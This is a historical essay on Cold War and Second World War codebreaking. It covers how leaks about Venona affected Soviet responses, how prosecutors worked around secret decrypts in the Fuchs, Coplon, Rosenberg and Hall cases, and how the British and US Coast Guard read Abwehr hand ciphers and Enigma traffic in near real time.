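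Philby also had reason to fear for himself. In December 1949, two months after he arrived, Arlington Hall matched some KGB traffic between Moscow and London from September 1945. Igor Gouzenko, the GRU cipher clerk, had defected that month, and Philby had warned the KGB about it. On 17 September Moscow told its London residency that information from STANLEY (Philby's cover name) was correct.

The codebreakers first recovered Philby's cover name, STANLEY, in late September 1951, three months after his recall. In an October 1955 report, Gardner was still asking how STANLEY could have known about Gouzenko, and noted that a member of Parliament had just named Philby as a suspect. Philby could have known for almost six years that this traffic was vulnerable.

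### What a warned sender can repair

Arlington Hall already had copies of the telegrams, and as NSA's public history points out, the Soviets could not get them back. Replacing a codebook would have protected only later messages.

Moscow could still have done something about its duplicated pad pages, depending on how many copies clerks had used:

| Copies of the page used | What Moscow could do |
|---|---|
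| None | Withdraw the pads |
| One | Destroy the unused copy, which keeps the first message safe |
| Both | Nothing, if the Americans had both messages |

To recall the duplicate pads, the centre that made them would have needed records of which pads it had duplicated, and couriers would have had to collect them from missions around the world.

Moscow apparently did not stop using duplicate pages promptly, because the KGB's link with Canberra went on using copies of pages from 1943 trade telegrams until 1948. If Moscow had destroyed the unused copies in 1945, when Weisband joined the Russian section, neither the trade telegrams nor the Canberra messages would have become readable this way. Perhaps he did not yet understand or report the duplication, or the KGB failed to act on it. The reuse ended in about 1948, the year of the KGB memorandum on his material. His reports may finally have had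 an effect, or the stock of duplicates may just have run out.

Moscow could also warn or withdraw its agents. It had its own copies of the telegrams, so it could check which people they described, but it might not know which messages the Americans could read. Maclean and Burgess are the only clear case of agents escaping because of a leak about Venona. British and American investigators identified Klaus Fuchs in August 1949, before Philby reached Washington. Harry Gold, David Greenglass and the Rosenbergs were all still in the United States when the FBI arrested them in 1950. Joel Barr, an engineer in Julius Rosenberg's network, disappeared from Paris that June, but Gold's arrest was public by then and could have been enough to warn him.

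The KGB was slow to rescue even Weisband. He had asked for asylum because he feared an investigation at Arlington Hall, but Moscow did not agree until April 1950, the month York named him. Withdrawing agents is also risky, because investigators can infer from a sudden disappearance that somebody has warned the suspect.

Gardner and his colleagues meanwhile kept reading the messages. By mid-1952, about 65 Americans had been identified or confirmed from the telegrams as working for the KGB. By that November, Gardner had translated, at least in draft, 468 messages sent between New York and Moscow from April 1944 to January 1945. According to another part of NSA's classified history, the old traffic went on producing counterintelligence leads for thirty years.

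### Signs of a betrayed break

Codebreakers who suspect a leak usually have to judge from the other side's behaviour, and the clearest sign would be a cipher that changes soon after they break it. Clarke and Rear Admiral Joseph Wenger, another senior codebreaking official, told the FBI that they had feared a leak because the Soviets changed their domestic systems every time Arlington Hall broke into one.

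That pattern is suspicious but can mislead, because codebreakers are most likely to notice a change when it stops them reading messages. A better test is whether systems they have not broken change just as often. If they do, a general security programme is a more likely explanation than a spy. A simultaneous change in several Soviet systems is also ambiguous, because the KGB controlled cipher policy for the whole government and could have ordered a general overhaul.

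Other signs have innocent explanations too:

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A change at very short notice | The KGB's new indicator in 1944 | A false alarm or an administrative reason |
| Traffic leaves the radio | The Soviet landline order of 1948 | Landlines are safer anyway |
| A colleague is curious about others' work | Weisband | He was sociable, and helping people was part of his job |
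| A suspect vanishes before questioning | Maclean | He noticed that he was under surveillance |

The absence of abrupt cipher changes does not prove that Moscow was unaware its messages were being read. If Moscow had slowed the changes, as Weisband asked, they would have looked more like routine maintenance.

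## Acting on the decrypts without revealing them

The government charged only a handful of the Americans identified from the telegrams with espionage, and no prosecutor ever showed a jury a decrypt. An investigator who knew a name only from a decrypt could look for other evidence and prosecute, question the suspect in the hope of a confession, remove him from secret work or keep watching him, or do nothing.

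Officials could prosecute a suspected spy, question him, watch him, or do nothing, and all four options had drawbacks. It was hard to prosecute without revealing why the investigation began. Questioning warned the suspect, who might then say nothing. Watching him gave him time to leave, as Donald Maclean did in May 1951 while British officials were still preparing to question him. Doing nothing protected the codebreaking but left the spy in place.

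### Five outcomes

| Person | Evidence besides the telegrams | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | His confession | Pleaded guilty in 1950; 14-year sentence |
| Judith Coplon | Her arrest with government documents | Two convictions, neither of which stood |
| Julius and Ethel Rosenberg | Testimony of relatives and associates | Convicted in 1951, executed in 1953 |
| Theodore Hall | None that prosecutors could use | Questioned in 1951, never charged |
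| William Weisband | A former agent's statement | One year in prison for contempt |

In the autumn of 1949 Fuchs told the security officer at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, that his father was moving to East Germany. This gave William Skardon of MI5 a reason to question him. Skardon could begin with the father's move and then accuse Fuchs of passing secrets, without explaining how he knew. Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and pleaded guilty, so nobody had to justify the original suspicion in court.

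FBI agents questioned Hall and his friend Saville Sax in March 1951, and both denied everything. Harry Gold had met David Greenglass and could name him, but Hall had used other couriers, none of whom confessed. The telegram giving Hall's full name and age was some of the clearest evidence in Venona, but prosecutors could not use it. Benson and Warner think the government probably could not have made a case against Hall without revealing the codebreaking.

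At the Rosenbergs' trial, prosecutors relied mainly on testimony from the Greenglasses, Gold and Max Elitcher. The jury therefore convicted Julius without seeing the decrypts, which were the strongest evidence against him. It convicted Ethel largely on testimony that her brother later disowned, and her lawyers never saw the telegram reporting that she "does not work", which they could have used in her defence.

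Weisband's accuser, Jones Orin York, could describe only what had happened in 1941 and 1942. An espionage trial would also have meant discussing Weisband's access to Arlington Hall's Soviet work. When he failed to appear before a grand jury investigating Communist activity, prosecutors had an offence they could prove without mentioning codes. They dealt similarly with William Perl, an aeronautical engineer, who went to prison for perjury after denying that he knew Julius Rosenberg.

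### Coplon's two trials

The FBI identified Coplon as SIMA in December 1948. It then tapped telephones, followed her and routed documents through her office at the Justice Department as bait. On 4 March 1949 agents arrested her in New York with Valentin Gubitchev, a Soviet official at the United Nations, and found some of the documents in her purse.

The FBI now had to explain in court why it had started watching her. According to Benson and Warner, J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, or less probably someone above him, forbade agents to mention the telegrams. Robert Lamphere testified that the suspicion came from a reliable "confidential informant" that was not a wiretap. The source was indeed not a wiretap, but "informant" was a misleading word for decrypted telegrams.

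The wiretaps made the evasion more damaging. In the late 1930s the Supreme Court had ruled that federal prosecutors could use neither tapped conversations nor evidence that the taps had led them to. Once Coplon's lawyers showed that the FBI had tapped her telephone, the government had to prove that its case came from other sources. The telegrams about SIMA would have shown that the FBI suspected her before it listened to any calls, but the government could not produce them.

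The FBI had to rely on its agents' word instead. Before the second trial, Judge Sylvester Ryan held a hearing in Manhattan on how much of the case came from wiretaps. Time's *What the FBI Heard* reported that 77 FBI agents testified or submitted affidavits. One, T. Scott Miller, testified that he had not known of the taps in May, but later admitted that he had seen and destroyed records of the tapped conversations as early as February. The defence therefore had little reason to believe the FBI about its unnamed informant.

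Coplon was convicted in Washington in 1949 of taking the documents, and in New York in 1950 of conspiring with Gubitchev to pass them on. Judge Learned Hand considered her guilt plain, but the New York appeals court reversed the second conviction in December 1950 because the FBI had arrested her without a warrant and the trial judge had let the government withhold some wiretap records from the defence. The Washington appeals court accepted the arrest, but ruled that she should get a new trial if the FBI had listened to her calls with her lawyer. Benson and Warner count both convictions as overturned, although the Washington ruling was conditional. The government never retried her and dropped the charges in 1967.

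Concealing the telegrams made the case against Coplon harder to defend, but the illegal taps and the missing warrant did more harm. Agents had watched her meet Gubitchev twice before the arrest, so they could probably have applied for a warrant without mentioning codebreaking.

### Belmont's memo of February 1956

On 1 February 1956 Alan Belmont of the FBI sent his superiors a memo on whether to use the decrypts as evidence. The FBI declassified the memo in 1999 because it wrongly thought Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan had cited it in a book. Moynihan had earlier complained that the FBI was withholding Venona records from Congress, and the FBI's director had responded by having his staff search the basement.

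Walter and Miriam Schneir, long-standing critics of the case against the Rosenbergs, then quoted it at length in *Cables Coming in From the Cold*, published in The Nation. They describe Belmont as the FBI's number-three man, but he told the commission on President Kennedy's assassination that he had headed the domestic intelligence division until about 1961 and was promoted only then (*Testimony Of Alan H. Belmont*).

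Belmont recommended against using the decrypts, though he saw possible benefits. He thought they might allow the government to prosecute Coplon again, along with members of Gregory Silvermaster's group, and to show that Elizabeth Bentley had told the truth.

His first objection was that a court might exclude the telegrams as hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. A KGB officer's report about LIBERAL was hearsay because the defence could not question the officer. An exception covered statements that one conspirator makes to further the conspiracy, and a request to Moscow for money to pay an agent might have qualified. But prosecutors at that time first had to connect the defendant to the conspiracy with other evidence. The exception might have let them add telegrams to the testimony against Julius Rosenberg, but it would not have helped them against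 Hall.

Belmont also warned that the messages were full of gaps and that almost anything in a translation "may in the future be radically revised". Benson and Phillips found that Arlington Hall and its successors had revised and reissued most translations of the American and London traffic at least once, and at least one of them eight times. A defence lawyer could have asked which version the jury was supposed to believe. That objection was much weaker for some telegrams, such as the one naming Hall, which did not depend on a doubtful word.

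Uncertainty about cover names was a more serious problem, and Belmont gave an example. The FBI had first identified ANTENNA as Joseph Weichbrod, and a jury might well have found the match convincing. Weichbrod was about the right age, had a Communist background, lived in New York, had attended Cooper Union, had worked for the Signal Corps at Fort Monmouth and had a wife called Ethel. But ANTENNA was Julius Rosenberg, and the Cooper Union detail came from the misread telegram about Alfred Sarant.

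Belmont's strongest objection was that the government would have to call codebreakers as witnesses, and that defence lawyers could ask for their own experts to check the work. History News Network's *Venona Ten Years Later* (2005) explains that the lawyers could also argue that undeciphered messages might clear their clients. Answering these requests properly would have revealed how the Americans had found reused key and rebuilt the codebooks.

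Coplon's first trial had already shown how this could happen. The judge ordered the FBI to produce the reports behind the papers in her purse, which made public the unverified gossip they contained about well-known people. Sixteen months after the memo, the Supreme Court strengthened the defence's position in the case of Clinton Jencks, a union official. According to Oyez, an online archive of the court's cases, the court ruled 7–1 that the government should have produced its reports despite its security concerns. If the government refused to produce such reports, it would have to drop the prosecution.

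Belmont's political objection was that 1956 was an election year. Republicans could use the decrypts to attack the Democrats over wartime spying, and Democrats could accuse the FBI of hiding the evidence from them. This objection was about keeping the FBI out of trouble and had no bearing on whether the evidence was sound or a trial would be fair.

He also wanted to hide from the Soviets how much the Americans had read. History News Network calls this fear largely unwarranted because Weisband and Kim Philby had already told Moscow a good deal. But both had lost their access by mid-1951, and the Americans first broke into messages in the older Petsamo codebook in December 1953. Neither spy could have reported that success, so there was still something to keep secret in 1956.

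The Schneirs dismiss the need for secrecy as a "cover story" for the weakness of the evidence. The Coplon case counts against this, because the FBI was already hiding the telegrams in 1949. Belmont's memo cites both secrecy and weak evidence. The two problems reinforced each other, because the government could overcome doubts about a translation only by explaining how the codebreakers had produced it.

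### Who was told

At first, Arlington Hall had no settled way to distribute Meredith Gardner's findings. In the summer of 1947, Colonel Harold Hayes stopped distribution of Gardner's first special report and made himself the only recipient of the second. According to NSA's classified history, Gardner had orders to withhold the material from the British, the Navy and later the CIA. He can hardly have kept it from the British after Philip Howse joined him that autumn.

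The arrangement with the FBI began irregularly. Wesley Reynolds, the FBI's liaison officer, believed that Colonel Carter Clarke had taken a risk by hinting at the break, probably without his superiors' approval.

The CIA waited much longer for access. A few of its officers saw early cover-name reports through a joint office with the Army and Navy, but when that office asked for more in early 1949, Clarke apparently told his subordinates to provide nothing. The CIA's William Harvey received a formal briefing in August 1952, and the agency got its first full translations in 1953. Benson and Warner think the Americans almost certainly missed opportunities to use the telegrams because of these restrictions. The restrictions also kept Venona from many intelligence officers who, knowing only the public evidence, dismissed the spy cases as hysteria.

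Nobody has settled whether President Truman knew about Venona. The best evidence that he did not is an FBI memo of October 1949, which Moynihan published in *Secrecy* (1998). According to the memo, Admiral Earl Stone, the new head of military codebreaking, wanted to inform the president and the CIA. Clarke objected and took the matter to General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Bradley sided with Clarke and said he would tell the president himself if the contents ever required it, but no record shows that he did.

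Jerrold and Leona Schecter, however, argue in *Sacred Secrets* (2002) that Truman did hear about the work. They rely heavily on the recollections of Oliver Kirby, who had run the Russian section, and date the first briefing to June 1945. At that point Clarke could have described only an attempt to break the messages, since Gardner did not read his first phrase for another year. Kross, in a popular history, finds it odd that officials did not tell President Roosevelt, but he died before the codebreakers had any results to report.

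Truman's public statements suggest that he was not told about the decrypts or was not persuaded by them. In 1948 he called the Hiss affair a "red herring", and in his memoirs he wrote that the security agencies had kept the country "almost totally free" of wartime espionage. The Hiss remark is weak evidence, because the FBI did not connect ALES with Hiss until 1950. The memoirs are harder to explain if anyone had briefed him properly. Most likely he received some of the results, such as Hoover's letters to his aides about the 1950 arrests, but did not learn that the cases had started with decrypts.

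The Schneirs also reject a claim by the historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr that the decrypts helped lead Truman to set up his loyalty checks for federal employees. They are right that the evidence is missing, and the claim also fits poorly with the dates, since Truman signed the order in March 1947, four months before Gardner's first report on cover names.

Truman did have warnings from other sources. In November 1953 Attorney General Herbert Brownell accused him of promoting Harry Dexter White despite FBI reports that White was a spy. Time's *The White Case Record* printed Brownell's argument that the government need not keep a man in office "simply because a criminal conviction could not be obtained". Hoover told a Senate committee that month, in testimony Time also printed, that seven FBI communications to the White House between November 1945 and 24 July 1946 had named White.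 None of them can have come from Venona, because Gardner read his first phrase a week after the last of them.

Truman replied that he had let White's appointment to the International Monetary Fund go ahead to avoid alerting the people the FBI was investigating. Hoover testified that he had not agreed to this. The decrypts would not have resolved their disagreement about whether to remove a suspect or watch him.

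### Moynihan's criticism of the secrecy

Moynihan chaired a federal commission on government secrecy in the mid-1990s and pressed for the release of Venona. He argued that agencies hoard or trade secrets as if they were property, so the people who make decisions may never see them. Moscow knew about the codebreaking through its spies, while the American public, and in his view the president, did not. He thought that publishing the telegrams in 1950 would have convinced the left that Soviet espionage was real, and so prevented both McCarthy's excesses and the habit of dismissing every accusation as McCarthyism.

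Benson and Warner, writing for the NSA and the CIA, accept part of this. They say secrecy had "a political and social price", because one side suspected that the government was protecting spies and the other that it was framing innocent people. But they think secrecy was reasonable at the time. The United States was fighting in Korea and feared war with the Soviet Union, so officials did not want to give up any codebreaking advantage, even one that Moscow might already know about.

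Another difficulty with Moynihan's proposal is that the telegrams were only partly read in 1950. The FBI still listed LIBERAL as unidentified in late June. Publishing the telegrams that spring would have released the faulty description of ANTENNA and hundreds of cover names with no known owners, just as McCarthy was making accusations from lists of supposed Communists. The Schneirs write that McCarthyism "fed on names", and the telegrams would have supplied more of them.

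Publishing the decrypts might not have settled the argument. After 1995 many people who had defended Julius Rosenberg, including his sons, accepted that he had spied, but the disputes over Hiss and Ethel Rosenberg continued. The telegrams would probably have changed some minds, as Moynihan believed, but probably fewer than he hoped.

His criticism is more persuasive about who should have been told privately, and about the secrecy of later decades. Bradley could have told Truman without telling the public. After the project closed in 1980, there was no ongoing translation work to protect, yet the government waited another fifteen years to release the translations.

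### The 1980 Act and the second evidence trail

Fear of disclosure was still discouraging prosecutions in the 1970s. The record of a 1978 Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing lists eleven questions that the Justice Department asked before it began an espionage or leak investigation. One was whether the agency concerned would declassify the information for a trial. Defendants who knew secrets could also threaten to reveal them in court unless the government dropped the charges, a tactic called graymail.

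Congress responded with the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980. A defendant must tell the government before trial what classified information he expects to disclose. The judge then decides, in a closed hearing if necessary, whether it is relevant and admissible. The government may offer a summary or admit certain facts instead, if the defendant can defend himself about as well as with the original. If the judge rejects the substitute and the government still refuses to disclose the information, the judge can dismiss charges.

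The Act does not guarantee that the government can keep a defendant's classified evidence out of court. Richard Craig Smith, a former Army intelligence specialist, was accused in 1984 of selling secrets to a Soviet officer and said he had been working for the CIA. Prosecutors asked the judge to exclude all his classified evidence, arguing that his story was a "total fabrication". The judge refused in his *Memorandum Opinion & Order*. An appeals court later required a stricter test for admitting such evidence, but a jury acquitted Smith in 1986.

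If the Act had been in force in 1951, prosecutors could have learned before a trial which codebreaking secrets they would have to reveal. But the Act did not change the rules on hearsay or make it easier to match a cover name to a person, so Hall would still have been very hard to convict.

Investigators can also avoid the problem by collecting a second set of evidence and never mentioning the first. In 2013, Reuters journalists John Shiffman and Kristina Cooke reported that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration passed on tips from intelligence intercepts and other secret sources. The unit told agents to "recreate" the investigation so that it appeared to have started some other way. Officials call this parallel construction.

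Critics object that a defendant who does not know about the original source cannot challenge its legality or ask whether it contains anything in his favour. The judge may not know about it either. Prosecutors reply that a confession or a seized document can be sound evidence whatever led investigators to it. That answers doubts about the new evidence, such as the documents in Coplon's purse, but it does not justify misleading a court about where a case began.

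## Reading agents' messages while they are at work: the Abwehr ciphers

British codebreakers often read the messages of the Abwehr (German military intelligence) within days, while the agents involved were still in the field, whereas Arlington Hall worked on old KGB telegrams.

Many Abwehr agents had to operate their own radios and encipher their own reports. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios* quotes Michael Howard, an official historian of British wartime intelligence, on three problems this raised for agents in Britain: they needed a radio, had to avoid detection and had to use a secure cipher. A codebook or printed one-time pad would incriminate an agent if the police searched his room, so the Germans preferred ciphers that he could memorise or work from an ordinary novel. These were much easier to break than a properly used pad.

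### Listening for Germany's replies

The Radio Security Service (RSS) began as a British hunt for spies' transmitters. According to Mowry's NSA history, *Cryptologic Aspects of German Intelligence Activities in South America* (2011), which also covers the British effort, the only illicit signals the RSS found coming from Britain at first were those of SNOW. SNOW was Arthur Owens, a German agent whom MI5 already controlled.

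Two Oxford academics, the physicist E. W. B. Gill and the young historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, analysed the intercepts. According to War and Son's *Before Bletchley*, Gill reasoned that if an agent in Britain could hear Germany's replies, the RSS could hear them too. The Germans had given SNOW a cipher for his reports. MI5 knew how it worked, and Gill used it as a starting point for deciphering other messages. In 1940 he and Trevor-Roper began to read some of them.

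By January 1940 the RSS had identified three groups of stations. One included a ship anchored near Bergen in Norway, whose communication with SNOW revealed it. The second mainly interested the French. The third was the Abwehr's worldwide network, which was too large for the armed services' overworked intercept stations, so the RSS took it on.

American codebreakers also read what was probably SNOW's traffic. In October 1940 the US Coast Guard intercepted messages from England to Germany in a cipher based on two concentric alphabet discs. The agent set his personal key letter against the day of the month and read off the substitute letters. Anyone who had worked out the discs needed at most 26 trials to find the day's setting. The Americans solved the messages, found that they were in English and alerted the British, who had already arrested the agent and taken over his station.

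### A cipher made from a novel

Many Abwehr hand ciphers were transpositions, which keep the letters of a message but change their order. In a system that Hamburg used with its station at Valparaiso in Chile, the agent had a secret number and a copy of a novel. He added his number to the day and the month to find the page that supplied his key. On 5 March, an agent with the number 28 would turn to page 36 (28 + 5 + 3).

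Suppose, in an invented example, that the key letters on page 36 are MARKET. The agent numbers them in alphabetical order, so A is 1, E is 2 and so on. He then writes "convoy sailed at noon" underneath, in rows:

| M | A | R | K | E | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | O | N | V | O | Y |
| S | A | I | L | E | D |
| A | T | N | O | O | N |

To encipher the message, he copies out the columns from top to bottom in the order of their numbers. Column 1 gives OAT, column 2 gives OEO, and the whole message becomes OATOE OVLOC SANIN YDN. The recipient has the same novel and can rebuild the grid.

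A codebreaker can recognise this type of cipher because the letters that are common in ordinary text are also common in the cipher text. He guesses the number of columns, here six, and cuts the text into strips: OAT, OEO, VLO, CSA, NIN and YDN. If he suspects that the message begins with "convoy", he can put the strips in order by their first letters. Two strips begin with O, so he tries both arrangements and chooses the one that makes the second row SAILED rather than SEILAD. The third row confirms the choice, and the order of the strips gives him the key for any other message enciphered from that page.

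Real keys were longer, typically sixteen to twenty-odd letters, and the Valparaiso agent also inserted dummy letters at places the key determined. But longer messages gave codebreakers longer strips to test. Two messages of equal length on the same key helped even more, because the right arrangement had to produce readable text in both.

In June 1941 Hamburg told Valparaiso to take its keys from a particular edition of the novel *South Latitude*. It presumably sent this instruction in the cipher the Coast Guard was already reading. Once the Americans had the book and the agent's number, they could look up each day's key the same way the agent did.

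Some circuits combined transposition with substitution, which was harder to solve. But on a new link with Spain, Hamburg sent two messages and then carelessly repeated them two days later in a different encipherment. By comparing the two versions, the Coast Guard removed the substitution and recovered two keys together.

### Strachey's section

At the end of 1939 the British set up a section for these hand ciphers at Bletchley Park, the wartime home of what is now GCHQ. Oliver Strachey headed it, and its decrypts circulated as ISOS, short for "Intelligence Services, Oliver Strachey" (other documents give "Illicit" instead of "Intelligence"). By mid-1943 the section was reading about 150 radio circuits and receiving 150 to 200 messages a day.

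Mowry, relying on an American colonel's report of a visit in 1943, describes how Bletchley Park handled messages that would soon be out of date. Staff in a watch room worked around the clock to translate the decrypts and repair garbled text. Typists made sixteen English copies of each. Twice a day the section sent the results to MI5, MI6, the RSS and the three service ministries. Its staff also indexed people, places and cover names so they could connect a name in a new message with earlier mentions.

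### An Enigma without a plugboard

The Abwehr's more important stations used a version of Enigma, the German cipher machine that resembled a typewriter. Pressing a key sent an electric current through three wired wheels to a reflector, which sent it back through the wheels by another path to light a lamp for the enciphered letter. The right-hand wheel moved one place with each letter, so the substitution kept changing. At certain positions, called turnovers, this wheel also moved the next one.

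The German army's Enigma also had a plugboard, whose cables swapped pairs of letters before and after the current passed through the wheels. Ten cables could be arranged in about 150 trillion ways. The Abwehr's Enigma had no plugboard, so a codebreaker who knew the wiring only had to find the order of the wheels and their settings.

The Abwehr Enigma's wheels moved in a more complicated way than the army machine's. Carter explains in *The Abwehr Enigma Machine* that its three wheels had 11, 15 and 17 turnovers, while an army wheel had one or two. The reflector also moved, while the army's stayed still. The wheel next to the right-hand one moved on average once every one and a half to two and a half letters, depending on which wheel was on the right.

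Codebreakers had attacked the army's messages successfully by matching the ciphertext with a guessed phrase of a dozen letters or more, often assuming that only the right-hand wheel had moved. This method failed against the Abwehr machine because its middle wheel would almost certainly have moved several times in a dozen letters, at points nobody yet knew.

### How Knox worked out the machine

Dilly Knox, a veteran codebreaker at Bletchley Park, took on the problem in August 1941, with a team that included Mavis Lever and Margaret Rock. They had no machine and no known text. They knew only that each message contained an eight-letter indicator, which told the recipient how to set the wheels.

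Knox assumed that the operator chose a four-letter setting and enciphered it twice. If so, the first and fifth letters of an indicator stood for the same unknown letter, as did the second and sixth. In Carter's example, one indicator is AOQSTRTN, which links A in first place to T in fifth. Another indicator links T to Q in the same way. Following these links through a day's indicators produces the chain A-T-Q-C-L-P, which then returns to A. The second and sixth letters also produce chains, including O-R-L-X-M-K.

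On some days, a chain in one set could be turned into a chain in the other by replacing each letter with the next one in the order of the German keyboard, which starts QWERTZU. O-R-L-X-M-K, for example, became A-T-Q-C-L-P. Knox realised that this would happen if all three wheels and the reflector moved together between the first and second letters, and again between the fifth and sixth. The wiring would then make the same connections as before, but one place further round. He called joint movement at both points a "crab" and joint movement at only one a "lobster", because he regarded it as half a crab.

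Knox inferred from crabs that the reflector moved and that the wheels had many turnovers. If every wheel position is equally likely, wheels with 11, 15 and 17 turnovers will all be ready to turn over together about once in six letters (11/26 × 15/26 × 17/26), compared with once in 17,576 for wheels with one turnover each. The frequent turnovers made guessed phrases hard to use, but they also revealed the machine's design.

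Next the team had to find the settings themselves, and here the operators helped by choosing first names, runs of keyboard letters and obscenities. Carter gives a simplified example with these indicators:

| Indicator | Setting | How the codebreaker finds it |
|---|---|---|
| SYAY VQYG | ELSA | Guess |
| TZAY SKYG | LISA | Guess; it shares the third and fourth letters |
| LZEY QKMG | TINA | Follows from the first two |
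| UYTY WQFG | OLGA | Needs a lobster |

Enigma worked in both directions, so if L became T in first place, as it does in the guess LISA, T also became L there. The third indicator begins with L, so its setting begins with T. The same reasoning gives I in second place and A in fourth, and T-I-blank-A suggests TINA.

For the last line, the codebreaker assumes a lobster between the first and second places. LISA shows that I and Z are swapped at the second letter. Moving both one step along the keyboard order gives O and U for the first letter, so an indicator that begins with U has a setting that begins with O. The setting's second and fourth letters are already known to be L and A, which suggests OLGA. A wrong guess usually led to a contradiction, and the team had to start again.

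With enough settings, Knox could recover the wiring of whichever wheel was on the right that day, and over time the wiring of all three. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines, dates his success to October 1941, while Mowry dates it to Christmas Day. The first numbered decrypt dates from 25 December, so Knox may have worked out the machine in October but not read a message until December. The decrypts circulated as ISK, "Intelligence Services, Knox". Knox was already ill with lymphoma and died in February 1943, by which time Peter Twinn had taken over the section.

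In mid-1943 the section received about 350 messages a day and read about 300. A new key normally took one to three days to solve, and less when Spanish messages were urgent during operations in the Mediterranean. The section still did most of the work by hand, using short guessed phrases. Many of these phrases came from ISOS, because the Abwehr sometimes discussed the same matters in both types of cipher.

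Crypto Museum puts the total number of ISK messages at 140,800 by the end of the war, or about 114 a day, well below the rate of 300 in mid-1943. Part of the gap may arise because the total probably counts the serial numbers Bletchley Park gave its decrypts, each of which covered about two messages on average. By June 1943 Bletchley Park had issued 115,000 of these numbers, a little over half of them for ISOS. That leaves roughly 100 a day for ISK since the break, which is close to the average of 114. The number of ISK messages was therefore probably higher than 140,800.

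### What the British could do with current messages

The Abwehr often used its radio network to arrange agents' journeys, and Mowry lists "slipping agents through to their destination" among the main topics of ISOS. If the British read such a message in time, they could be waiting when the agent arrived.

Enigma did not provide all these warnings. The Abwehr had been sending agents to Britain since September 1940, fifteen months before the first ISK decrypt, so any warning from Abwehr messages in those months must have come from the hand ciphers. A letter reproduced in *The German Enigma Cipher Machine* corrects Harry Hinsley, the chief official historian of British wartime intelligence, who said in a 1993 talk that reading Enigma had enabled the British to capture every spy who came to Britain.

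Decrypts also helped interrogators. If they already knew a prisoner's cover name, his training and the station that had sent him, they could ask him questions they knew the answers to and quickly find out whether he was lying. They had to be careful not to reveal how much they knew, since a prisoner might find a way to tell others.

The third use was to check whether the Germans believed the false reports that MI5 was sending them through captured agents. Abwehr stations forwarded agents' reports to one another and to Berlin, with comments, and asked about individuals' loyalty and reliability. These messages gave the British evidence of German opinion that the captured agents could not supply.

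The Abwehr's station at Bordeaux listened to distant agents and forwarded reports that Hamburg had missed, including messages from a New York station that the FBI controlled. The Coast Guard saw signs that the Germans knew this. Bordeaux still re-enciphered the messages on an Enigma with a plugboard, the most secure machine the Germans had. The Americans already had the New York texts, so they used them as cribs and solved that machine too.

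Intercepted messages don't necessarily show who is controlling an agent. The Coast Guard had studied another FBI-run station, on Long Island, and taken it for a genuine German one. It learned of its mistake only in July 1941, when the FBI arrested thirty-three agents and told the press.

### The arrest of Osmar Hellmuth

In Mowry's history, the best-documented case of a decrypt leading to an arrest involves the SD, the Nazi Party's intelligence service and the Abwehr's rival. In 1943, the Allies were reading messages that the SD's network in Argentina sent to Berlin.

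One of its agents, Hans Harnisch, claimed to represent Heinrich Himmler personally and had contacts at the top of the Argentine government. After talks that included President Ramírez, the government appointed Osmar Hellmuth, a naval officer, as consul in Barcelona, not knowing that he worked for the Germans. The post was a cover for a journey to Germany, where he was to confer with the SD, promise that Argentina would not break off relations, and arrange for an Argentine tanker to bring home German arms.

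The Allies learned most of this from the network's messages. Hellmuth sailed for Spain on the *Cabo de Hornos*, which made a routine stop at Trinidad, then a British colony. On 4 November 1943 British officials took him off the ship and arrested him. Argentina protested, but changed its position when it learned what he had been doing. In December it told Britain that it had cancelled his appointment and that the British could do as they liked with him once he was released and his papers withdrawn.

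The British could stop a passenger in one of their own ports without producing a decrypt, and the Germans evidently did not conclude that their cipher was broken. On the day of the arrest, the Argentine station told Berlin that a new Enigma had arrived, using an old Enigma that the Coast Guard could read. Two days later it complained that sending a new key using the old one was a fundamental blunder. After several weeks of confusion over the settings, the Germans got the new machine working, and the Coast Guard solved it as well.

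### The Coast Guard and the arrests in Brazil

The US Coast Guard's codebreakers had started with the radio messages of liquor smugglers. Elizebeth Friedman ran the unit in 1937, when budget cuts had left it with five people. Lieutenant Commander L. T. Jones commanded it during the war. By July 1943 it had twenty-three staff. More than 10,000 of its wartime translations survive.

In 1941 it was reading messages from several German networks in Brazil, which reported on shipping and on American war production. Brazilian police rounded up many of the agents on 18 March 1942. The American embassy had apparently suggested the arrests, and had promised to give decrypts to the police as evidence.

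The Navy reluctantly agreed to supply some, but only messages in a cipher that the Germans had abandoned the previous September. The State Department, however, had already given Brazil large files of complete texts obtained from the FBI, including hundreds of Coast Guard decrypts. Brazilian officials showed them to prisoners under interrogation and even asked one man to help translate some obscure passages. Almost immediately, the Germans changed the ciphers on all their clandestine circuits.

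The public knew nothing of the codebreaking. Frank Lewis, who also traced reused key through the Soviet trade telegrams, recalls in *German Agent Systems of World War II* that news magazines credited undercover police with the arrests in South America. These stories would have been good cover, but the prisoners had already seen the decrypts.

The Coast Guard recovered from the change. On the new circuits with Chile and Lisbon, the Germans shifted each letter of a message by an amount that depended on the next letter of a passage in a book. The codebreakers hoped that the Germans had used ordinary alphabets, in normal or reverse order. They had, and the Coast Guard began to read the messages and later identified the books.

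Other changes did stop the codebreakers from reading messages. In November 1943 Berlin and Madrid began to disguise the page numbers that identified their keys, and the Coast Guard never read that system again. In May 1944 the two stations replaced it with Enigma, a more sophisticated system that the Coast Guard could nevertheless solve.

After Brazil, American officials became more cautious. In April 1942 a conference at the State Department discussed a rule that nobody should close a clandestine station of interest to the Army or Navy, or arrest its operators, without the approval of the heads of both services. The British had argued in January for letting such stations run, since the Allies could never suppress them all and could at least listen to the ones they knew about. The Navy later stopped giving the FBI complete texts. In response, J. Edgar Hoover threatened to shut down the Argentine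 and Mexican networks, but did not.

### Live and delayed reading compared

| | Venona | ISOS and ISK |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Usually years | Often days; an ISK key took one to three days |
| Coverage | At best 49% of New York's KGB telegrams in a year (1944) | About 86% of ISK messages in mid-1943 |
| Main use | Identifying agents after the event | Catching agents, questioning them and checking deception |

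The coverage figures are not strictly comparable. The ISK figure is a share of the messages the RSS intercepted, and some links were harder to read than others. The section estimated its coverage at 95 per cent for Spain and 75 per cent for the Balkans.

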